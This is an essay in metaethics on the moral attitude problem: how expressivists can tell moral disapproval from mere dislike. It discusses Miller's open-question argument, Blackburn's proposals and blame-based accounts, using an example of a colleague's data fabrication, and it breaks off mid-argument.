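# How expressivists can tell moral disapproval from mere dislike

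## What expressivism says and why disapproval has to be told apart from dislike

Expressivism is a family of theories in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are rather than which of them to accept. According to expressivists, moral sentences express desire-like attitudes, and those attitudes explain what the sentences mean. On their view, a person who judges that stealing is wrong disapproves of stealing, and she expresses that disapproval when she says "Stealing is wrong". Cognitivists hold instead that she has a belief about stealing and that her sentence states that belief.

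Much disapproval has nothing to do with morality, such as a diner's disapproval of the soup. Expressivists therefore have to say which attitude is the moral one, a task the philosopher Alexander Miller named the moral attitude problem in 2003. Most of the debate concerns wrongness-judgements, the states of mind that people normally express by sincerely saying that an act is morally wrong. Thinking an act wrong differs from thinking a person vicious or an outcome bad, and an expressivist may need a separate attitude for each.

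### Beliefs and attitudes

Many philosophers explain the difference between belief and desire with a shopping list, an analogy that G. E. M. Anscombe published in 1957. Björnsson and McPherson give a short version in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*. A shopper carries a list that is meant to guide what he puts in his cart. A detective follows him and keeps a list that is meant to match what he puts in it. Suppose that both lists include eggs and the cart has none. The shopper should go back for eggs, whereas the detective should cross eggs off her list. A desire is like the shopper's list and a belief is like the detective's. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, and they call states like the shopper's list non-cognitive attitudes. Expressivism's older name, non-cognitivism, comes from this term, and many writers still use the two names interchangeably.

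Sinclair, in *Ethical Subjectivism and Expressivism*, draws the same distinction by the role each state plays in action. An attitude gives a person a goal and some motivation to pursue it, while a cognition represents the world and leaves open what to do about it. Someone who wants chocolate and believes there is some in the fridge will go to the fridge, unless a stronger desire to lose weight keeps her away. Neither the desire for chocolate nor the belief would be enough on its own to make her go.

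Sinclair's class of non-cognitive attitudes includes emotions, preferences, intentions, aversions and even phobias, so anyone who calls a wrongness-judgement a non-cognitive attitude has not yet said much about it. On Björnsson and McPherson's definition, a non-cognitivist can also accept that a wrongness-judgement can include beliefs. The non-cognitivist needs only to hold that the non-cognitive parts are fundamental to explaining how people agree and disagree about morality.

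### Expressing an attitude and reporting one

Expressivism is easy to confuse with subjectivism, the view that moral sentences describe somebody's attitudes. For a simple subjectivist, "Murder is wrong" means "I disapprove of murder", which is a true or false statement about the speaker's own psychology. For an expressivist, the speaker is expressing her disapproval rather than describing it, as a football supporter expresses support by cheering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* illustrates the difference with the example of dislike, which a person can convey by saying that she dislikes something or by hissing at it.

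The British philosopher A. J. Ayer gave the best-known early statement of expressivism in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He points out that a man can express boredom through his tone and gestures while talking about something else, without asserting that he is bored. Ayer thought moral words work in a similar way. In his view, someone who tells a thief "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the thief stole the money. The rest of the sentence expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would.

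Ayer also argued directly against subjectivism. A man who admits that he sometimes approves of what is wrong does not contradict himself, but he would if "wrong" meant "disapproved of by me". The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson added another argument in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), where he imagines one speaker saying "This is good" and another denying it. If each is describing his own desires, they mean only "I desire this" and "I don't", and both can be right. Stevenson also objected that on such a theory a man could prove his moral judgements conclusively by showing that his introspection was accurate. In Stevenson's own account, people use moral language mainly to change what others favour and oppose. He compared the difference between the older theories and his own to the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it.

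Ayer and Stevenson disagreed about what this means for moral argument. Ayer accepted that people never really dispute about questions of value. When they seem to, he said, they are arguing about facts such as the agent's motive or the effects of the act, and when there are no more facts to argue about, they resort to abuse. Stevenson held that any adequate theory must preserve moral disagreement, and in later work he spoke of "disagreement in attitude", in which one person favours what another opposes. Later expressivists have mostly followed Stevenson. They must also explain sentences such as "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong", which a speaker can say without disapproving of anything, but that problem concerns the logic of moral language and arises whatever the moral attitude turns out to be.

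### What makes the view attractive

One attraction of expressivism is that it explains why moral judgements move people to act. Stevenson wrote of the "magnetism" of goodness, by which he meant that a person who comes to see something as good thereby becomes more inclined to act in its favour. Knowing that most people approve of something does not have this effect by itself. Expressivists add David Hume's premise that no belief can motivate anyone without the help of a desire. If moral judgements motivate without such help, they must themselves contain something like a desire.

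Critics dispute both premises, and they attack the claim about motivation by pointing to the amoralist, who accepts that an act is wrong and does not care. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who developed a related theory in the 1950s, replied that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many cognitivists do not believe this covers every amoralist. Björnsson and McPherson make a better reply by considering communities instead of individuals. A cynic or a depressive may still have the usual dispositions, and he lives among people whose moral judgements normally move them. But if a whole community attached a label to roughly the acts we think wrong, did so only out of curiosity, and had never been moved by the label, it would be much less clear that its members thought those acts wrong. The example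 supports the claim that moral judgement normally motivates, which is less than Stevenson claimed. A cognitivist can accept this weaker claim too, for instance by allowing that moral words express an attitude as well as state a belief.

The other attraction of expressivism is that it can explain how people with very different moral views disagree. Hare imagined missionaries who land among cannibals and find that they have a word of commendation, used much as English speakers use "good", which they apply to acts of violence and cruelty. If the word's meaning lay in the kinds of act each group applies it to, the missionaries and cannibals would be talking about different things and would not be contradicting each other. Hare thought it plain that the word should be translated as "good" and that the two groups really disagree. Expressivists can say that they disagree because the missionaries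 are against what the cannibals are for, which doesn't require the groups to share a description of goodness.

### The sports fan and the laboratory

This explanation of disagreement works only if the attitudes on both sides are moral. Björnsson and McPherson show this with a sports fan who boos her favourite team for playing badly. Her attitude towards the team is negative, but she need not disagree with someone who considers the players morally beyond reproach, and she might happily say the same. Hare's story has the same problem. If the cannibals used their word only to commend cruelty as a good show, a missionary could agree that it was a good show and still condemn it. Readers see a moral disagreement in the story because they have already assumed that both parties' commendations are moral.

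The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* uses an example about films to show why expressivists must tell moral disapproval apart from dislike. Jones disapproves of lying and of Quentin Tarantino's movies, while Smith disapproves of neither. Their only moral disagreement is about lying, but an expressivist who has mentioned only disapproval cannot explain why they don't also disagree morally about the movies. The entry also quotes Judith Thomson's remark that expressivists presumably do not want the belief that Alice ought to do something to be the same attitude of approval that Thomson has towards the sound of Alice's splendid new violin.

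Dana works in a research laboratory and fabricates data. Four of her colleagues object to the fabrication, each with a different attitude toward it. Ira finds Dana irritating, and the fabrication is one more irritating thing about her. Fay is afraid that the laboratory will lose its funding when the fraud comes out, and that she will lose her job. Greg, who cares about how a page looks, finds the faked graphs ugly. Wendy thinks the fabrication is wrong. All four want it to stop, and any of them might complain loudly.

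All four dislike what Dana is doing, in the broad sense of "dislike" that covers every negative attitude. Fay's aversion is prudential, meaning that she is against the fabrication because it would harm her. Suppose a fifth colleague says there is nothing wrong with making up data. He contradicts Wendy, but Fay can agree with him and still worry about her job, and Greg can agree and still wince at the graphs. Solving the moral attitude problem would mean identifying what Wendy has that Ira, Fay and Greg lack.

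### Why the answer may not mention wrongness

A cognitivist can give the obvious answer that Wendy objects to the fabrication because she thinks it wrong. Expressivists cannot start there, because they are trying to explain what it is to think an act wrong, and their explanation is that it consists in moral disapproval. If they then explain moral disapproval as disapproval of what one thinks wrong, the explanation is circular. Kauppinen (2009), in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, writes that expressivists "must be able to isolate specifically moral attitudes in non-moral terms". He takes this requirement from John McDowell, who was criticising the idea that people project their own reactions on to the world and so seem to find moral features there. As Kauppinen quotes him, McDowell thought such an account of a concept was undermined if "we cannot home in on the subjective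 state" behind the seeming feature "without the aid of the concept of that feature".

The requirement still allows expressivists to appeal to anger or guilt, provided that they can describe those emotions without building a judgement of wrongness into them. They may also appeal to what a person wants from other people, or to how she came to have her attitude.

Cognitivists face a version of the same question. If Wendy has a moral belief, something must distinguish it from her other beliefs, and calling it a belief about moral requirements does not help much. Hooker (2017), in *What makes a judgement a moral judgement*, calls this the "easy answer" and notes that it immediately raises the question of what makes a requirement a moral one. Still, the question is harder for expressivists, because they promised to explain the idea of wrongness in terms of attitudes. Cognitivists may leave that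 idea unexplained, though doing so is a drawback for their theory.

Ayer's account does not meet the requirement. He described the feeling behind "Stealing money is wrong" as "a special sort of moral disapproval", and elsewhere as ethical feeling. If the words "moral" and "ethical" are what identify the feeling, the account is circular. If Ayer meant that the feeling has its own quality, which people could recognise from the inside as they recognise nausea, the account is false. As Kauppinen says, no single distinctive feeling is present whenever a person sincerely judges something to be wrong. Wendy may be furious with Dana, weary or calm when she judges that Dana acted wrongly.

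The rest of Ayer's chapter does not distinguish disapproval from dislike either. He thought that people use aesthetic terms "in exactly the same way" as ethical ones, to express feelings and evoke a response, and he described the art critic as trying to make others share his attitude to a work. He left it to psychologists to describe the feelings that go with different moral words. This was enough for his purpose, which was to show that judgements of value state no facts, whatever kind of value they concern. But a psychologist would need to know which feelings to study, and that requires a way to tell disapproval from dislike. Stevenson's emphasis on influence does not settle the question, since people can try to spread their dislikes too. Fay may work hard to turn the whole laboratory against Dana, and Greg may want everyone to share his horror of the graphs.

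### Wrong, and not the thing to do

Some expressivists have been tempted to avoid the problem by arguing that the question that finally matters is whether an act is "the thing to do". The American philosopher Allan Gibbard uses this phrase for the verdict a person reaches after taking everything into account. The attitude this verdict expresses is comparatively easy to identify, because deciding that an act is not the thing to do is, roughly, planning not to do it.

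Björnsson and McPherson reply that this changes the subject, as Nicholas Sturgeon had argued before them. A person can rule an act out because it is illegal, rude or bad for her own prospects, and have no view on whether it is morally wrong. People also seem able to judge that an act is wrong and still decide to do it when their own interests are at stake. David Copp and David Merli have each suggested that a philosopher could be a realist about morality, holding that there are moral facts, and a non-cognitivist about the thing to do. Such a philosopher could accept everything said by an expressivist who falls back on all-in verdicts. In the laboratory example, Ira, Fay, Greg and Wendy can all conclude that fabricating data is not the thing to do, even if only Wendy has made a moral judgement in reaching that conclusion.

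## Miller's argument and the demand that others share the attitude

Miller (2003), in *An Introduction to Contemporary Metaethics*, argues that expressivists have not managed to say what Wendy has and her colleagues lack. His method comes from G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who attacked definitions of goodness in 1903. Moore's readers were to take a definition such as "good means pleasant", think of something they knew to be pleasant, and ask whether it was good. The question seems worth asking, whereas nobody who knows the words needs to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore concluded that "good" does not mean "pleasant". Kauppinen explains how Miller puts the same kind of question to definitions of moral disapproval:

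1. Take any definition on which moral disapproval consists in certain attitudes, all of them described without moral concepts.
2. Imagine a woman who has exactly those attitudes towards something.
3. Ask, in Miller's words, "But is she moralizing?"
4. If people who understand the definition, and who grant that she fits it, can still sensibly ask this, then having those attitudes is not the same as disapproving morally.
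5. The definition is therefore false.

An expressivist can respond by adding a condition, but Miller can then ask his question about the longer definition.

Kauppinen distinguishes a direct and an indirect version of Miller's argument. In the direct version, Miller describes someone who fits the definition but whose disapproval could still be aesthetic, a matter of taste in food, or otherwise non-moral. In the indirect version, Miller starts from the claim that anyone who judges an act wrong is disposed, other things being equal, to demand that others share her attitude. He then argues that a person could fit the definition without having this disposition. In both versions, he objects that the definition under-discriminates, meaning that it counts non-moral attitudes as moral.

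### Approving of one's own disapproval

Miller's main targets are two proposals by Simon Blackburn, a leading contemporary expressivist. In *Ruling Passions* (1998) Blackburn suggests that a person's values are those of her concerns that she is "also concerned to preserve". On this proposal, a woman morally disapproves of lying if she disapproves of it and also approves of her own disapproval. Her approval is a higher-order attitude, which means an attitude towards another attitude. She would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to lies, whereas a smoker who is trying to give up would gladly lose his craving.

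Miller's direct argument against this proposal uses the example of Richard Wagner's music. A woman may disapprove of the music on aesthetic grounds, approve of her disapproval and resist all pressure to give it up, perhaps because she thinks a taste for Wagner would coarsen her ear. She fits the definition, but she need not think anyone does wrong by staging the operas or enjoying them.

Blackburn could answer that the higher-order approval has to be moral approval, but then the definition would contain the idea it was meant to explain. He could also point out that his sentence is about values in general. A considered distaste for Wagner is an aesthetic value, so this kind of stability might still distinguish values from cravings. But the example shows that stability cannot distinguish moral values from other values.

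Harold (2008), in *Can Expressivists Tell the Difference Between Beauty and Moral Goodness?*, describes in more detail how people form higher-order attitudes about art. In his example, Betty thinks the poet Ogilby a better writer than Milton. She then reads David Hume's essay on the standard of taste, finds that literary experts all prefer Milton, and comes to disapprove of her admiration for Ogilby. Harold argues that higher-order attitudes can be aesthetic even though attitudes are not beautiful or ugly, because people have ideals about the kind of reader or listener they would like to be and judge their tastes by them.

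Harold thinks conflicts like Betty's can help expressivists. He compares her with Adam, who condemns torture in every case. Adam also disapproves of any absolute condemnation when sticking to it would have worse consequences than making an exception. If he comes to believe that torture sometimes has better consequences than the alternatives, he will disapprove of his own absolute condemnation, and Harold thinks Adam should then give it up. Betty, by contrast, may go on admiring Ogilby. Harold calls Adam's attitude "compliant" and Betty's "recalcitrant". He says they differ because first-hand experience has a special authority in matters of taste. Someone who trusts the experts may believe that a painting is beautiful before she has seen it, but if she sees it and finds only ugliness, she should give up her earlier opinion.

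Harold's test improves on Blackburn's proposal because it concerns what a higher-order attitude can do to the attitude below it. The woman who hates Wagner could come to disapprove of her hatred and still be entitled to it. However, Harold concedes that prudential attitudes seem to be compliant too, so the test does not separate Fay from Wendy. It is also unclear whether Adam and Betty differ. A man whose parents taught him that playing cards is sinful may still wince at a card game long after he has rejected their teaching. Harold can say that the wince is not an attitude in his sense, because he distinguishes consciously accepting a norm, which a person is disposed to avow, from merely having the corresponding habits of feeling. But one could say the same about Betty. Perhaps she no longer judges Ogilby the better writer and simply enjoys him more. Harold answers that reading Ogilby gives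 her a reason for her judgement as well as pleasure, but a reader who doubts this will also doubt that she differs from Adam.

### From preference to demand

Blackburn's other proposal, which he calls emotional ascent, ranks preferences by what a person wants from other people. Plain preferences are at the bottom, and preferences that we would like others to share are above them. Preferences that we demand of others are higher still, meaning that we are averse to people who lack them or find ourselves opposing those people. At this level, Blackburn wrote in 2002, "we begin to enter the territory of ethics". A person can go further by opposing those who tolerate people without the preference. If Wendy has gone that far, she is against fabricating data, against colleagues who don't mind it, and against a head of department who sees no harm in their indifference.

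The connection between morality and agreement is an old idea. In a passage that Kauppinen quotes, Hume says that a man who calls someone his enemy speaks "the language of self-love" and expresses sentiments peculiar to himself. If he calls the person vicious or depraved, he expresses sentiments in which he "expects all his audience are to concur with him". Blackburn's proposal also separates moral disapproval from many ordinary dislikes, since most people who hate coriander, for example, have nothing against those who enjoy it.

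Against this proposal Miller uses his indirect argument. He starts from the same observation about agreement and asks exactly what the moral judge demands:

1. Someone who judges murder wrong is disposed, other things being equal, to demand that others share that very attitude.
2. According to Blackburn, she morally disapproves of murder if she disapproves of it and demands that others disapprove of it too.
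3. The disapproval she demands of others could be disapproval of any kind, or it could be moral disapproval in particular.
4. If any kind will do, her demand would be met by people who merely found murder ugly. But she would not be content with that.
5. If she demands moral disapproval, the definition of moral disapproval mentions moral disapproval and is circular.

The fourth step relies on a seemingly obvious claim about the example. In Miller's words, "it wouldn't be enough, for example, for others to find murder merely aesthetically displeasing". He sees no way to repair the proposal.

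Decades before Miller, the American philosopher William Alston found a similar circle by a different argument in *Moral Attitudes and Moral Judgments*. He asked what makes being for or against something a moral attitude. The simplest answer is a readiness to make a moral judgement about it. Alston thinks this answer puts the boundary in the right place, since dogs and small children cannot make moral judgements and we do not credit them with moral attitudes. But expressivists cannot use it if they explain moral judgements as expressions of moral attitudes. They would be explaining each in terms of the other, which Alston called "a small circle indeed".

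Miller seems to have kept his argument unchanged in the second edition of his book, *Contemporary Metaethics* (2013). On the moral attitude problem, Harold cites pages including 43 to 51 and 88 to 94 of the first edition, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites pages 39 to 47 and 81 to 87 of the second. The two discussions are the same length in both editions and are still in the treatments of emotivism (the theory of Ayer and Stevenson) and of Blackburn.

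### A definition that refers to itself

An expressivist can escape the circle that Miller describes by defining the attitude by its role and letting the description of the role refer back to the attitude. A person is in state of mind S towards a thing if she is in a state that disposes her to oppose both the thing and other people's not being in S towards it. According to the expressivist, to disapprove morally of murder is to be in S towards it.

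This definition uses S twice but contains no moral concept. Similarly, a chain letter can be defined as a letter with instructions to send on copies of that same letter, and anyone can identify one from this description without already having the idea of a chain letter. Kauppinen uses the same device to explain what moral judges demand on his account. They want others to adopt an attitude that plays "the same functional role in their mental economy", however those people came to have it.

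The definition also handles Miller's example as he states it. Someone who merely finds murder ugly and does not care what others think of it is not in S. The moral judge opposes people who are not in S, so she will not be content with him.

A musical snob can also be in S. She hates Wagner, despises people who enjoy him, and has no patience with friends who say that tastes differ. She wants others not only to find the music tedious but to be as militant about it as she is. By the definition, she morally disapproves of Wagner's music. Yet she can say, sincerely and without contradicting herself, that liking Wagner is merely contemptible taste and not morally wrong.

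A related difficulty arises if everyone comes to loathe murder for its ugliness, and to loathe anybody who does not feel the same. The moral judge then has all the agreement she demands under the definition. She might be glad if there were fewer murders, but still think that nobody else had understood what was wrong with them. So the self-referring definition removes the circularity from Miller's indirect argument, but his direct argument is as effective against it as against stability.

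Blackburn might reply that such a snob really has begun to moralize. He denies that there is a sharp boundary between aesthetic and moral attitudes, and his example is an advertising company's plan to put a disc into space that would look about as large as the moon and display slogans. He thinks that aesthetic revulsion at the plan turns into moral revulsion without a break, and elsewhere he cites the variety of moral emotions as a reason not to seek a strict definition. Miller answers, as Harold reports, that even without a strict definition we need at least a loose account of why moral and aesthetic attitudes so often seem different and even conflict. The snob is not a borderline case like the disc, because she draws the distinction herself and says which kind of attitude she has.

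Kauppinen gives an example with an even more extreme demand for agreement. Bob is outraged at anyone who beats him at bingo or outbids him at an auction, and he rages at the rain when it makes him uncomfortable. He expects everyone to share his disapproval, disapproves of people who feel no guilt for beating him fairly, and calls them "vicious" and "depraved". He never considers how things look from anyone else's position. Kauppinen thinks Bob is at best imitating moral judgement. This example is less persuasive than the snob, because Bob uses moral words and some readers will think he makes moral judgements, though ridiculous ones. A reader who agrees with Kauppinen has a further reason to reject the definition.

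An expressivist could try to exclude the snob by adding a condition about reasons. Alston considers the suggestion that an attitude is moral if only facts about other people's interests are relevant to whether it is justified. The snob's hatred of Wagner would fail this condition if she hates the music because of its harmonies. But Alston doubts that a definition can limit moral reasons in this way. A believer who condemns an act solely because God forbids it is surely making a moral judgement, even if some philosophers think he has the wrong reason. Someone who rules out his reason seems to be taking a side in a moral dispute rather than saying what all moral positions have in common. Followers of Ayer and Stevenson would also have to give up something the two men thought a merit of their theories, namely that no objective standard determines what counts as a reason for or against a moral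 judgement.

### Wanting compliance and wanting agreement

A demand that others share an attitude is different from a demand that they behave in a certain way. A town council wants every driver to obey the parking rules, but it does not usually care whether drivers think illegal parking is wrong. A smuggler might want the whole country to condemn smuggling, since he would then have fewer competitors, but he does not want everyone to stop, because he intends to continue.

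Hare's universalizability requirement concerns consistency, though it is easily mistaken for a demand for agreement. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who commends one thing for its non-moral features is inconsistent if they do not commend another thing with the same features. If it is wrong for Stan to lie to his teacher but not to his mother, the two lies must differ in some other way, such as his reasons for telling them. Likewise, Wendy cannot condemn Dana's fabrication and excuse an exactly similar one of her own.

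Universalizability therefore requires Wendy to judge everybody's acts by the same standard, but not to want other people to use it. She could be consistent without caring what her colleagues think. Universalizability also does not distinguish moral judgements from others. A critic who praises a film for its plot and photography ought to praise another film just like it, and if Greg finds one graph ugly, he should find an exact copy ugly too.

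It is also doubtful that everyone who makes a moral judgement demands agreement in Blackburn's sense. A vegetarian who thinks it wrong to eat meat may want other people to stop and think they are mistaken, but know that decent people disagree with her and feel no hostility to them for their opinion. On Blackburn's proposal she has not quite entered the territory of ethics, which seems false. Miller's version allows for her to some extent, because he says only that a moral judge is disposed to demand agreement if other things are equal, and her respect for other people's judgement might stop her from doing so. Surveys can measure how often people want their moral opinions shared, but even a strong tendency would not show that the demand is part of what it is to judge an act wrong.

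Harold suggests a weaker connection that suits the vegetarian better. He thinks that a moral attitude lets a person infer that everyone ought to adopt the same attitude, whereas a prudential attitude does not. In his notation, H!(P) implies H!|(x)Ox|H!(P)||. H! expresses a favourable attitude, and the part after the second H! says that every person x ought to adopt the favourable attitude towards P. The vegetarian can accept the corresponding inference about disapproval without opposing anyone who rejects it. But Fay cannot infer from her fear for her job that a stranger in another country ought to be against Dana's fabrication.

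Harold offers this as a sketch, to be used together with his test of compliance. That test is meant to separate moral attitudes from aesthetic ones, and the inference about everyone is meant to separate them from prudential ones. An expressivist who combines the two must still say what "ought" means in the formula. The moral "ought" would make the account circular again, while a more general "ought" may allow other attitudes to meet both conditions. A logician who disapproves of a fallacy thinks that everyone ought to disapprove of it, and if she came to think her disapproval misguided, she ought to give it up. But she need not think that committing the fallacy is morally wrong.

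### What an open question shows

The fourth step of Miller's original argument is open to doubt. Kauppinen points out that Miller has to assume that people don't find the question open for some uninteresting reason, such as lacking competence with the concept, making a slip, or facing a true definition that is not obvious. People knew how to use the word "water" long before anyone knew that water is H2O. They could have wondered whether something made of H2O was water, but their wondering would not have shown that water is something else. Even truths that need no experiment can be hard to see. A whole number is divisible by nine if and only if the sum of its digits is, but many people who understand both conditions can sensibly ask whether every number that meets one also meets the other.

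The philosopher Sebastian Köhler has used this point to defend expressivism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks expressivists can identify the moral attitude with more familiar attitudes in either of two ways that some of their opponents use for moral facts. They can treat the identity as a discovery, like chemists' discovery of the nature of water, or as a conceptual truth that is not obvious, following David Lewis's approach to definition. On either view, people might still ask "But is she moralizing?" even if the definition is correct.

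This is a good reply to the claim that every non-moral definition must fail, but it is much less effective against Miller's examples. The defender of "water is H2O" does not have to explain away a glass of H2O that is plainly not water. The snob, however, fits the self-referring definition and seems plainly not to be making a moral judgement. People can answer the question of whether she is making one, not just wonder about it. A theory can sometimes overturn such a confident verdict, as when zoologists persuaded people that whales are not fish. An expressivist who wanted to say that the snob is moralizing would need a similarly successful theory, and Blackburn's brief, tentative remarks do not supply one.

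Miller has good counterexamples to stability and to the demand for agreement, but he has not shown that his general recipe will produce one for the next proposal. To show that, he would need to know what the failed definitions leave out.

### The authority of moral judgements

Kauppinen tries to say what the proposed definitions leave out. He notes that people who accept Moore's argument about goodness usually also explain why the question stays open. Non-cognitivists, for example, may appeal to the link between judgements of goodness and motivation. In the case of moral disapproval, he explains it by saying that moral judgements have a special authority, which the attitudes in the proposed definitions lack. He calls this authority "practical clout", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Richard Joyce.

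A person who thinks that morality requires something of her does not treat the requirement as just one more concern to weigh against the rest, and she may disregard other considerations altogether. Suppose Dana offers Wendy a share of the grant if Wendy keeps quiet. Wendy may think that the money should have no influence on her decision at all, rather than that it counts for something but honesty matters slightly more. She also thinks that she and others would be seriously at fault if they ignored the moral requirement, whatever they wanted and, fundamentally, whatever the head of department or any other authority said.

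Approving of one's own attitude is not enough to distinguish moral disapproval from dislike. A music critic who hates Wagner may approve of her hatred and want to keep it, but still accept a large fee for sitting through *Parsifal* without thinking that she must therefore refuse. The example also suggests that the demand for agreement may result from the authority a person gives to a requirement. Wendy may want her colleagues to condemn fabrication because she thinks that the requirement to report honest data applies to them as well as to her. The snob can demand agreement just as forcefully out of vanity or devotion to music. Kauppinen regards Miller's point about demanding agreement as a step towards the idea of authority.

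Kauppinen's explanation has limits. Many moral considerations are modest, and nobody thinks that a promise to meet for lunch silences everything else. He allows for this by saying only that moral demands *may* silence other considerations and that many moral judgements have this special force. A more serious difficulty is that the snob also thinks people are at fault for loving Wagner, whatever they enjoy. Her idea of a fault is different from Wendy's, but an expressivist cannot describe the difference by saying that Wendy has a moral fault in mind. Expressivists can therefore learn from Kauppinen's explanation what their definition has to account for, but they still need the definition. Kauppinen also uses the explanation against Allan Gibbard's proposal, which ties judgements of wrongness to guilt and anger, because he thinks that a person could accept norms for feeling guilty without regarding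 the act as morally ruled out.

### Dana's critics again

Ira, one of the four people who object to Dana's fabrication, finds his irritation tiresome and would be happy to lose it. He does not care whether anyone else finds Dana irritating. He therefore meets neither of Blackburn's conditions, and both proposals rightly count his attitude as mere dislike.

Greg is harder to exclude. He is proud of his eye for a well-made page and wants to keep it. He despises colleagues who aren't bothered by Dana's graphs, and he complains about the head of department for tolerating them. His disapproval is now stable, he demands that others share it, and it fits the self-referring definition. But he would stop disapproving if Dana learned to draw attractive graphs of her invented data.

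Fay can go through the same stages. She approves of her fear because it keeps her alert to threats to her job. She is angry with colleagues who are not afraid, since careless people are more likely to let the fraud come out, and she wants everyone in the laboratory to be as worried and as strict with one another as she is. If she learned that nobody outside would ever check the data, she would lose her fear, and with it her anger at her relaxed colleagues.

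Wendy would object to the fabrication even if the graphs were beautiful and the secret safe. She may be less insistent than Greg or Fay that others agree, because she is shy or respects other people's judgement. Greg and Fay can agree with the fifth colleague that making up data is not wrong, and still demand that everyone in the laboratory share their hostility to what Dana is doing.

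## Whether a link to blame marks out moral disapproval

Greg can want the whole laboratory to hate Dana's graphs without thinking that she ought to feel guilty about them. Several philosophers distinguish moral disapproval from other kinds by its link to guilt and blame. In *A Gibbardian Account of (Narrow) Moral Concepts*, Darwall (2022) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who wrote that we do not call an act wrong unless we mean that the person ought to be punished for it, if only by his own conscience. Allan Gibbard turned Mill's remark into an expressivist theory in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990).

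### Gibbard's norms and Schroeder's "being for"

In its simplest form, Gibbard's theory is that to think an act wrong is to think it rational for the agent to feel guilty about it and for others to be angry with him. Gibbard holds that thinking a feeling rational is itself a non-cognitive attitude, which consists in accepting norms that permit or require the feeling. In later work he spoke of plans instead of norms. As Björnsson and McPherson put it, someone who thinks that John acted wrongly plans to resent him, and plans to feel guilty in the event of being John. Gibbard adds that she must make these plans from a standpoint of full but impartial engagement.

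Gibbard has since given up the word "plan" because he kept having to explain that he did not mean it in its ordinary sense. In his 2022 reply to commentators, he writes about what a person requires of herself, permits herself or forbids herself. In every version of his view, to think an act wrong is to endorse certain emotions, which is different from having them. Wendy can be too tired to feel angry with Dana and still hold that anger is warranted, while Ira can be furious with her and think his fury silly. Gibbard therefore avoids the objection to Ayer that no single feeling is present in every moral judgement.

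In *Being For* (2008), Mark Schroeder proposes a variant in which calling an act wrong expresses the attitude of being for blaming people for it. *The Frege-Geach Objection to Expressivism* (Köhler 2012) explains that Schroeder wanted to solve a problem about negation. If "Murder is wrong" expresses disapproval of murder, it is unclear what "Murder is not wrong" expresses. It cannot be disapproval of not murdering, because "Not murdering is wrong" expresses that. On Schroeder's account, someone who says murder is wrong is for blaming people for murder, and someone who says it is not wrong is for *not* blaming people for murder. These attitudes conflict because a person cannot both blame people for murder and not blame them for it.

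This fits the disagreement in the laboratory. Wendy is for blaming people for fabricating data, and the fifth colleague, who says there is nothing wrong with it, is for not blaming them. Greg and Fay can agree with him, since their complaints weren't about blame.

### Guilt, regret and embarrassment

Björnsson and McPherson mention several advantages of linking moral disapproval to guilt and resentment. The link separates the question of whether an act is wrong from whether to do it, all things considered. It also explains why someone who wants you not to do something, but insists he wouldn't hold it against you, does not seem to think it wrong.

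The link to blame distinguishes moral from prudential aversion because different emotions move people to do different things. Mason (2023) says in *Morality and Blame* that fear moves people to get away from danger, while guilt moves them to make amends. Resentment and indignation move them to get the offender to feel guilty and make amends.

Suppose each of Dana's critics had faked the data instead of her. Fay would fear discovery, and if she lost her job she would bitterly regret the fraud, but only because of her own loss. If the fraud stayed hidden, she would have nothing to regret. Greg would be embarrassed by his ugly graphs and would redraw or hide them. Aesthetic displeasure mostly affects what people choose to look at and recommend, such as films and museums. Wendy would feel guilty. She would want to retract the paper and apologise to the colleagues who had relied on her figures,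 even if nobody had found her out.

The critics also want different things from Dana. Ira may lose his temper with her, but he does not think she owes anyone an apology for being irritating. Wendy thinks Dana should admit what she did and make amends.

The link to blame also handles the musical snob better than the demand for agreement did. She despises people who enjoy Wagner, but she does not think they should feel guilty or owe anybody amends. If she did, her claim that it was only a matter of taste would be much harder to believe.

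Darwall describes another dispute that the link to blame helps to explain. Two people agree that it would be morally best for someone to make a great personal sacrifice for the good of others. One thinks morality requires whatever does the most good, and the other thinks it permits people to decline when they would have to give up a great deal. Both favour the sacrifice, so favouring and opposing cannot explain their disagreement. On Darwall's view, they disagree about whether a person who declined without an excuse would be to blame.

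### The thought inside the feeling

But guilt seems to be the feeling that one has done something wrong. If guilt contains that thought, Gibbard's account is circular, because it explains thinking an act wrong as endorsing a feeling that the act was wrong. Gibbard recognised this danger, as Kauppinen notes, and therefore treats guilt as a syndrome, a pattern of typical causes, expressions and tendencies to act that an observer could in principle identify without mentioning wrongness.

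Some evidence suggests that people can feel guilty without judging that they have done wrong. The man who still winces at card games because of his upbringing may also feel guilty after playing one, although he sees nothing wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) cites a finding by Grazyna Kochanska and colleagues that children as young as 22 months avoid people's gaze and grow tense after a mishap. Children that young probably have no concept of moral wrongness. But it is hard to tell whether they feel guilty or only worry about how an adult will react.

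Critics of Gibbard also cite young children, who, as the philosopher Shaun Nichols points out, can tell moral violations from breaches of convention before they have the concept of guilt. These children seem to judge that some acts are wrong, but they cannot be judging that guilt would be fitting. According to Björnsson and McPherson, Gibbard replies that they have only "near-moral" concepts. This is consistent with his treatment of guilt, because someone can feel an emotion without having a view about when it is warranted. But most parents would say that a child who objects to hitting because it is wrong has made a moral judgement.

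The example of the card player does not fully remove the circularity either. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and similarly, it may seem to the card player that he has done wrong even though he knows he hasn't. In that case, guilt involves an appearance of wrongness rather than a judgement of it, and Gibbard still needs the idea of wrongness to say what guilt is.

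Mason offers the best reply to this version of the objection. He is defending an analysis of wrongness itself, on which an act is wrong if it violates standards that would make a person a fitting target of guilt, resentment and indignation for violating them without an excuse. Expressivists can borrow his reply all the same. He says that the simplest form of the objection depends on two assumptions, and he rejects both:

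1. An emotion is fitting if it represents its object accurately.
2. Indignation represents the act as morally wrong.

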